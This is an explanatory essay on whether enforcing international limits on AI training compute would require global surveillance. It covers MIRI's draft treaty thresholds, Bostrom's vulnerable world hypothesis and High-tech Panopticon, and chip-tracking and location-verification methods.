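# Would policing AI computing power require global surveillance?

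## What it means to police computing power

Policing computing power means limiting how much computation anyone may use to build an AI system, and checking that everyone keeps to the limit. Several groups of researchers and campaigners want to do this worldwide, by treaty, because they think AI that is capable enough could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The approach is usually called compute governance, "compute" being shorthand for computing power. A worldwide limit would not work well unless someone could catch those who break it in secret. Opponents object that catching them would require global surveillance, which would itself be a catastrophic risk.

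### Training runs, chips and data centres

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a set of numbers, called weights, that together determine what the system produces from a given input. There may be billions or trillions of them. A computer sets the weights in a process called a training run, rather than engineers writing them by hand. It scores the network's performance at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of data. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

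The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each called a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). These totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation. FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or group of chips performs per second. Dividing the size of a run by the speed of the chips gives the time it takes.

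AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. Their capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the H100's speed at 989 trillion operations per second. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal, an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. But developers of the leading models need thousands of AI chips working in step, and they house them in data centres, buildings with fast cabling between the chips, heavy cooling and a large power supply. A data centre with 10,000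 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

### Why the proposals aim at chips

A new model also requires data, skilled people and good algorithms, and a treaty could in principle restrict any of these. The argument for starting with hardware is that it is hard to copy or hide. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that software costs almost nothing to duplicate, crosses borders in seconds and can be changed at once by anyone who has it. Chips have none of these properties, and auditors can count them and the operations they perform. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make.

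Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. AI chips also need a special fast memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An inspectorate that watched these few firms could follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory to its buyer. However, China has a growing supply chain of its own, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Inspectors watching factories would also miss the chips that have already left them. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world total of those chips at 20.2 million, using a count by the research group Epoch AI.

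Compute is also an imperfect thing to limit, because the proposals' supporters worry about what a model can do, and the size of its training run is only a rough guide to that. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by the time a developer can test it, a dangerous model may already exist. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests of finished models miss dangers no one has thought of. The proposals therefore accept a crude measure that officials can apply before training. Any limit will catch some harmless projects and may miss some dangerous ones, and it may miss more each year as better methods reduce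 the computing that a given capability requires.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI proposal, published in November 2025, is a complete treaty text with commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which the proposal says could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every other country. Either of the two could veto decisions, and a technical body would run inspections and keep the rules up to date.

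The core of the draft is a pair of compute thresholds:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand and disclose the code, the data and the expected FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must approve it in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can demand copies of the unfinished model or order a pause.
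- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body could grant exemptions for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not take those weights back, but it could forbid people to improve the models substantially.

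These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training runs of a size developers had already completed. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and because a run of 10^24 FLOP will yield a more capable model in a few years than it does now. They also describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

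A limit on training runs can't be enforced if the chips are hidden from inspectors, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept at a declared site that is open to inspection. Chips count as one group if they are in the same building, are connected by a fast enough link, or work on a task together. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small group might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, much as cloud computing customers already do.

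The limit of 16 H100s is based partly on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. (Coarser number formats can double that, but training typically wastes about half of a chip's peak speed, so the two roughly cancel.) At that rate, someone with an unregistered group of chips just under the limit could reach the monitored band, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule leaves out nearly all private individuals.

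Large groups of chips matter so much because they can break the ban quickly. By the same calculation, a thousand H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and a hundred thousand would do so in under three hours. Inspectors who knew only about the largest sites would miss many smaller ones that could also break the ban.

The draft covers more than training runs and existing chips. Inspectors would track new chips from fabrication to installation. Governments would restrict research that would make dangerous AI cheaper or easier to train. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If a state or group continued its project despite these measures, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project by other means.

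### Other thresholds, and the laws that exist

Other proposals set different limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, combines national laws with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Aguirre wants hard caps on both training and the speed at which models run, with reporting duties below those caps. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would use controls on chips to block large training runs.

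Two laws already use compute thresholds, but neither forbids a training run of any size or requires anyone to register chips. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest companies must also publish a safety plan.

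| Proposal or law | Training banned above | Lesser duties above | Chip or speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Groups over 16 H100-equivalents registered and watched |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (disputable) | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Regulated above 10^17 FLOP/s, banned above 10^19 |
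| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (reporting) | Reporting above 10^18 FLOP/s, cap at 10^20 |
| EU AI Act | No ban | 10^25 FLOP (notification, risk assessment, incident reports) | None |
| California's SB 53 | No ban | 10^26 FLOP (publication, incident reports) | None |

The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, who also list 10^25 FLOP as a ban in the plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues. That plan gives 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the stricter reading may well be the intended one, but it does not appear in the earlier plan. Aguirre's speed limits apply to how fast a model runs once it is in use, whereas the MIRI rule applies to possession of the chips, whatever they are used for. For scale, 10^18 FLOP/s is roughly the speed of a thousand H100s.

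The compute caps in the MIRI and Aguirre bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A hidden group of a thousand H100s could break the MIRI ban in twelve days but would need 32 years to break Aguirre's, which is set at 10^27 FLOP. A government that chose the higher cap would need to worry only about very large secret facilities, which are hard to conceal, while one that chose the lower cap would have to find much smaller ones. The amount of monitoring required therefore depends heavily on which cap the negotiators pick, and they would have to pick without knowing at what level of computing power the danger starts.

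### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No such treaty exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one was missing. The United States and China have since begun to talk about AI, but they are nowhere near agreeing to cap training.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the White House that month, President Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The leaders did agree to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

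Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means. BigGo is a weak source for a diplomatic text, and "minimum guardrails" could cover almost anything. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite commitment, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work in practice. Just before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips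 to China.

Two rivals can promise to keep humans in charge of their weapons without counting chips. A training cap like MIRI's would demand much more of them, because each would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

### Three links in the claim

The claim that a system for policing compute would itself be a catastrophic risk is a chain with three links:

- **Detection.** Nobody can reliably catch covert training runs without intrusive monitoring, including of people who have nothing to do with AI.
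- **Capture.** A person, faction, firm or state could take over that monitoring and use it for its own ends.
- **Lock-in.** A system that someone has captured, or that has become too rigid to change, could last for ever.

Supporters of compute limits disagree about how intrusive detection would have to be. Aguirre denies that a cap needs "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", since a few large companies make and sell the relevant chips and could do most of the checking. Barnett and colleagues, however, list tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers among the measures that a halt to AI development might need, and they say only that consumer computers would "hopefully" be exempt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis includes the more extreme possibility that some technologies can be contained only by watching everyone.

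Scher and colleagues concede that their scheme risks capture, since governments could abuse parts of it, such as the centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They respond that an unchecked race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which they consider a much worse threat to freedom. That may be right, but it does not show that their own system would be safe. To avoid lock-in, they intend the restrictions to end once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they leave the exact conditions open.

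Policing computing power could require intrusive surveillance, concentrate power, or become permanent, and any of these could happen without the others. If chips could report how many operations they had performed and nothing else, detection would hardly affect the public, yet whoever could switch the chips off would have power over every business that relied on them. Alternatively, inspectors might have to pry into many people's lives while rival governments, each with a veto, kept anyone from seizing the system. A dictator might seize it but lose it within ten years. The system could also become permanent without ever being seized, if no government dared to be the first to lift the limits.

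## The argument that dangerous technologies require watching everyone

The worry that containing a technology might mean watching whole populations is older than proposals to limit compute. Its best-known form appears in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about inventions in general and treats AI as one example among several. Bostrom concluded that a civilisation able to withstand almost any invention would need ubiquitous surveillance, meaning continuous monitoring of everyone, and effective global government, neither of which exists now.

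Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't uninvent things.

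### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind the atomic bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion.

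Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the idea. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban all nuclear physics, expelled students would have wondered why, some would have guessed right, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery on their own. Confiscating the materials would have worked little better, because no society can give up metal, and a ban on glass and batteries would have left broken panes and hidden stocks everywhere. Meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have been destroying cities. Bostrom expects that governments would have ended up paying informers, raiding homes, monitoring people continuously and perhaps executing anyone caught with the materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario because the alternative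 is a collapse of law and order.

Nuclear bombs have stayed out of private hands in large part because one kind of material needed to make them is scarce. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that a kilotonne of explosive energy would cost only about $50,000 if someone could efficiently produce it from electricity. He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium.

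### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Put more exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly how the world works now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

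- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

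Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention. He thinks even people who distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could stop whole regions from being destroyed.

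He then sorts the possible black balls into types, and the surveillance argument depends heavily on which type a technology belongs to.

| Type | What makes the technology dangerous | Bostrom's example | Whose behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Potentially anyone's |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | Nuclear weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first | A few states or large organisations |
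| 2b | Very many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Much of the population's |
| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated, well-meaning people would go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | The developers' |

In Type 1, the more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still lead to devastation. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could produce a single small nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions, one successful group would be enough to cause devastation, which Bostrom would expect within a few years.

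Only Type 1 leads fairly directly to a need to watch everyone. Most polluters in a Type-2b world would be easy enough to catch afterwards, and it wouldn't matter if a few escaped. In a Type-2a world the danger comes from governments, and a government with perfect control of its own territory could still launch a first strike. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic policing might make this worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

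### Why he rejects the milder remedies

Stopping all technological development would avoid the black balls, but Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particular technologies while speeding up the defences against them, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. This gives more time to develop defences, but it doesn't help in the long run if the defence remains much harder to develop than the weapon.

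Changing people's motives also helps less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one willing user, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. This estimate treats each tenfold range in the number of users needed as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so it lowers the risk by roughly 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three such steps, and 5 per cent if it spans six.

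The remaining options are the more familiar tools of security policy. Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap, since other people can rediscover what one group has hidden. Deterrence makes sense against ordinary criminals, but someone who is happy to die won't care about getting caught. One developer's extra caution achieves little if less careful developers follow. He considers restricting materials a great way to deal with some threats, but it fails when too many parts of the economy need them, or when they are already everywhere by the time someone discovers the danger.

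Bostrom wants a general ability to survive black balls, including those nobody has imagined, so a remedy that worked for nine technologies out of ten would still fall short. He thinks this leaves two capacities, preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group and global governance strong enough to stop states. Some dangers would require both. If one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

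### The High-tech Panopticon

To show how intensive the policing might be, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers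 of the system's other possible uses.

He says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he wrote this, it was true by only one of the two usual measures of world GDP.

Statistics Times' *World population* gives 7.81 billion people in mid-2019, so the annual bill would have been about $1.09 trillion. That is 1.24 per cent of world GDP that year, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts at $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates. The price would have had to be about $113 or less for the cost to come in under 1 per cent. The claim does hold at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. The cost would have been 0.78 per cent of the IMF's PPP figure for 2019, $140.6 trillion, and 0.82 per cent of the $133 trillion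 that the World Bank estimated in 2020.

| Year | People | Cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.81 billion | $1.09 trillion | 1.24% | 0.78% |
| 2026 | 8.27 billion | $1.16 trillion | 0.92% | 0.52% |

By 2026 the claim is true on both measures, though partly because inflation has raised GDP in dollars while the table keeps the price at $140. Neither measure is obviously right, because cameras and servers trade on world markets, which favours market exchange rates, while the officers would earn local wages, which favours PPP. World averages also hide which countries would struggle to pay. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 is 14 per cent of the economy, so richer governments would probably have to fund the system there and might end up running it.

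More importantly, Bostrom introduces the $140 figure with an "if" and gives no breakdown of equipment, data storage or staff. His calculation shows that watching everyone would be affordable at that price, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build the system for that amount or that it would work. He also suggests the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but only if it works as advertised.

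### What Bostrom does and doesn't conclude

Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon in this paper, though readers sometimes think he does. He calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says his analysis gives a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok's critical essay, similarly points out that Bostrom's claim that mass surveillance would be necessary is about a world in which one malicious act could cause a pandemic that kills billions.

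Bostrom himself lists several dangers. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who believed everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. He also lists benefits besides preventing catastrophe, such as less crime and fewer wars, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar tension. Better surveillance could expose bioterrorists or people plotting a coup, but AI could also help a regime keep itself in power.

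Bostrom doubts that the surveillance system could be built in time if governments waited for a dangerous discovery, because it would take many years to build and the discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He also doesn't trust governments to cooperate once the danger is obvious, since they spent decades of the Cold War in fear of nuclear annihilation and achieved only limited disarmament. He raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and risky even if nobody intended to switch it on.

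Bostrom suggests that designers could reduce that risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and by showing each official only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is possible, but careful people would have to keep control of the project, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that even a well-intentioned system might be subverted. Nielsen is more hopeful about design, and asks whether engineers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He doesn't know how to build it. He is optimistic mainly because past surveillance systems served the regimes that built them, so other designs remain largely unexplored, and because companies such as Apple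 and Google have done less harm with their data than he would have predicted in 2000.

For now, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments could track key materials, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories and tighten suppliers' checks on customers. They could also restrict DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored providers, which would make DNA to order. These measures would affect only one profession and its suppliers.

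### Objections to the premises

Very few people want to kill on this scale. Terrorists generally have political aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. Cults that want to end the world won't bargain, but they tend to be small and poorly connected. People have had the means to do terrible things for decades and civilisation has survived, which suggests that catastrophes are harder to cause than they look, that the people who want them are not very competent, or that existing policing works.

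Bostrom replies that more than one person in a million would plausibly destroy a city if it were easy, which today would mean over 8,000 people. He doesn't derive this figure from data, but he notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The rarity of such people offers more protection when devastation requires many attacks. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, it would take hundreds of separate attackers, and their incompetence and bad luck would save many cities, whereas a single attacker would be enough with a pathogen that could kill billions.

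The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of people who would like to see civilisation destroyed isn't fixed. He thinks totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant fraction of them. Surveillance that crept towards totalitarianism could therefore create more of the people it was meant to catch, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who betrays humanity to aliens after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional example can show that the mechanism makes psychological sense, but it isn't evidence of how common it is. Ćirković recommends investing in deradicalisation and avoiding measures that make totalitarianism more likely. He also defends Bostrom against critics, noting that the measures Bostrom discusses grow with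 the size of the threat.

Another objection is that defences may improve along with weapons. Nielsen points out that no technology is dangerous in isolation. Fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building laws. Similarly, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a period of vulnerability can end once protection becomes affordable. But he doubts that protection will always be possible, and suspects nuclear weapons may be a case where it isn't.

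In AI policy, this has become an argument about where to spend money and effort. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments. It argues that efforts to keep such models from bad actors may divert money from repairing the computer systems the models could attack. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, however, the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is fundamentally different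 from earlier technologies because it can quickly become dangerous in many new fields at once. Resilience is a good answer to hacking because defenders can patch their software. It is much less clear what the equivalent defense against a hostile superintelligence would be, so people who fear that outcome have some reason to want prevention too.

Ćirković also objects that Bostrom treats invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. He thinks researchers could instead map the possible technologies and the links between them, identify the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares them to a good car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every detail of every part. Bostrom concedes some of this, and suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colour before anyone draws them.

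A map of dangerous technologies would also show malicious people where to look. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies. A map might also miss some dangers until people understand the science well enough to trigger them. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is virtually unknown. Its inhabitants would have to learn a great deal of chemistry before they had reason to suspect that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight, and by then anyone could do it. (He has done only basic checks on that chemistry.) AI is also hard to map because a model's abilities are so hard to predict before training.

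These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way. It concerns all possible future technologies, and as Nielsen notes, how dangerous each would be depends on what else exists at the time. Nielsen calls the rival view, that such dangerous inventions are extremely unlikely, the Friendly World Hypothesis, and complains that many technologists assume it without argument. The complaint is fair, but the difficulty of testing Bostrom's hypothesis also weakens the case for surveillance. If the strength of his reason for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and nobody can measure that probability, then nobody knows how much weight to give his reason against the better-documented dangers of surveillance.

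### Whether the argument applies to AI

Bostrom says little about AI in the paper, but he treats it as Type 2a. He suggests that in a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The remedy for that type is an agreement between the powerful actors, with inspections. For nuclear weapons, he would accept "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to guarantee that nobody rebuilds them, but the inspectors would monitor states and their facilities, which would not require putting cameras on individuals.

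Bostrom doesn't ask whether the ingredients of AI are scarce or widely available. By his own criteria, a large training run today is much closer to plutonium than to glass and batteries. The necessary chips come from a handful of companies, and a consumer PC would take roughly one to three centuries to perform the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. The draft also provides for moving small chip clusters into larger data centres, which closely resembles Bostrom's plan for DNA machines. Both would let people keep access to the service while inspectors watch a limited number of sites.

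The comparison with plutonium is imperfect, however, because hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry and a few specialised fields uses plutonium, whereas businesses everywhere want AI chips. Restricting the chips would therefore affect far more legitimate activity, even if most of it could continue over the cloud.

A more serious difference from plutonium is that a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the word "proliferation" for the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors, including those who might misuse them. This is already happening with hacking. According to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believe it is no longer possible to restrict AI's powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Anyone can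 download an open-weight model, and a limit on training can't control what people then do with it. To police that use, a government would have to look inside a great many privately owned computers. Whether AI requires something like Bostrom's surveillance therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to stop new models or to control existing ones, which is far more intrusive.

Several changes could make training itself resemble the easy-nukes case. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed until ordinary machines were enough. Consumer processors could become much faster, or people could learn to combine large numbers of them over the internet. A small amount of further training might also become sufficient to turn a published model into a dangerous one. In each case, the ingredients would be things millions of people already own, and inspecting factories and data centres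 would no longer be enough.

Bostrom's argument would then apply to AI, and in one respect more strongly than to bombs. Someone who detonates a nuclear weapon in a city almost certainly means to kill people. But if supporters of a ban are right that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, someone could cause a catastrophe while trying to make money or satisfy their curiosity. The rarity of mass murderers would be no protection, because many people are willing to break the law for ordinary reasons like these.

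Without a ban, this situation might never arise in exactly this form. By the time a hobbyist could train a given model at home, large companies would have had it for years, and the world would already have suffered the consequences or found a defence. An effective ban would remove those earlier developers. If it lasted until training became cheap, the first person to build a superintelligence could be someone working at home, and nobody would have a comparable system to defend against it. A ban would therefore make the later need for surveillance more acute, unless researchers used the time to work out how to build such systems safely. This isn't a decisive objection to a ban, since without one the large companies might cause the catastrophe first.

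The change would probably be easier to see coming than the sudden discovery in Bostrom's example, because governments could track chip sales and training costs and tighten controls in stages. A single published algorithm could still leave governments with less warning, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

Even then, a High-tech Panopticon would probably be the wrong tool. Bostrom says that the feasibility of prevention depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how observable it is, and whether watchers can distinguish it from acts they want to allow. A training run may last for weeks or months, and it continues while its owner sleeps. The owner mostly types, which looks much like any other programming. Bostrom notes that the tags would let the authorities read everything on a person's screen, but the authorities would still need to work out from the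 code how large the run was and whether it was legal. Records of the chips' computations or electricity use would often answer those questions more directly.

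## Monitoring declared chips and the work they do

To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors would have to know where AI chips are and what they are computing. Factory records, a registry of owners and location checks could show fairly cheaply where the chips are. Working out what they are doing is much harder, because the same chip can train an illegal model, run a chatbot or simulate the climate, and because owners don't want rivals to see their code. All of these methods work only if inspectors know the chip exists, so finding undeclared sites is a separate problem.

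### From the factory to the owner

A chip's record would start at the factory. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide able to make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer, which efficient AI training requires. He suggested that an international consortium monitor the production lines, for instance with continuous video of the key machines, much as nuclear inspectors monitor fuel production. The consortium would learn how many chips each plant makes. Manufacturers may regard that number as a trade secret, but it reveals nothing about the people who will use the chips.

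The plants produce wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, and other firms then cut up the wafers and package the chips. This later work is spread over more companies, so there are more places where chips could go missing. Shavit would require every firm in the chain to account for what it receives and passes on, and would make the last known holder responsible for any loss.

When a finished chip reaches its buyer, the consortium would enter the chip's serial number and the buyer's name in a directory. The owner would have to report any resale or damage, and the loss of a large number of chips would trigger an investigation. Inspectors could check the directory by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. An owner who had secretly sold one could not produce it.

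The directory would reveal roughly how much computing power each organisation has. That information is sensitive for a company competing with others, and more so for an army. The directory would list few private individuals, because data-centre operators buy most AI chips and Shavit would exempt the small share that individuals buy. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced as of 2023 were high-end AI chips.

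A directory that registered chips at the factory would leave out the roughly 20 million AI chips already sold. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to find any undeclared ones.

Exporters can also check buyers before a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes software that searches corporate filings for hidden links between a customer and companies under US restrictions. This can stop a front company from buying chips, but it can't show what happens to the chips after a sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, already struggles to enforce its rules with a small budget and outdated technology, and a worldwide registry would be a much larger job.

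### Checking where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip is supposed to be. To check remotely, a trusted server can send the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip obeys

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point.

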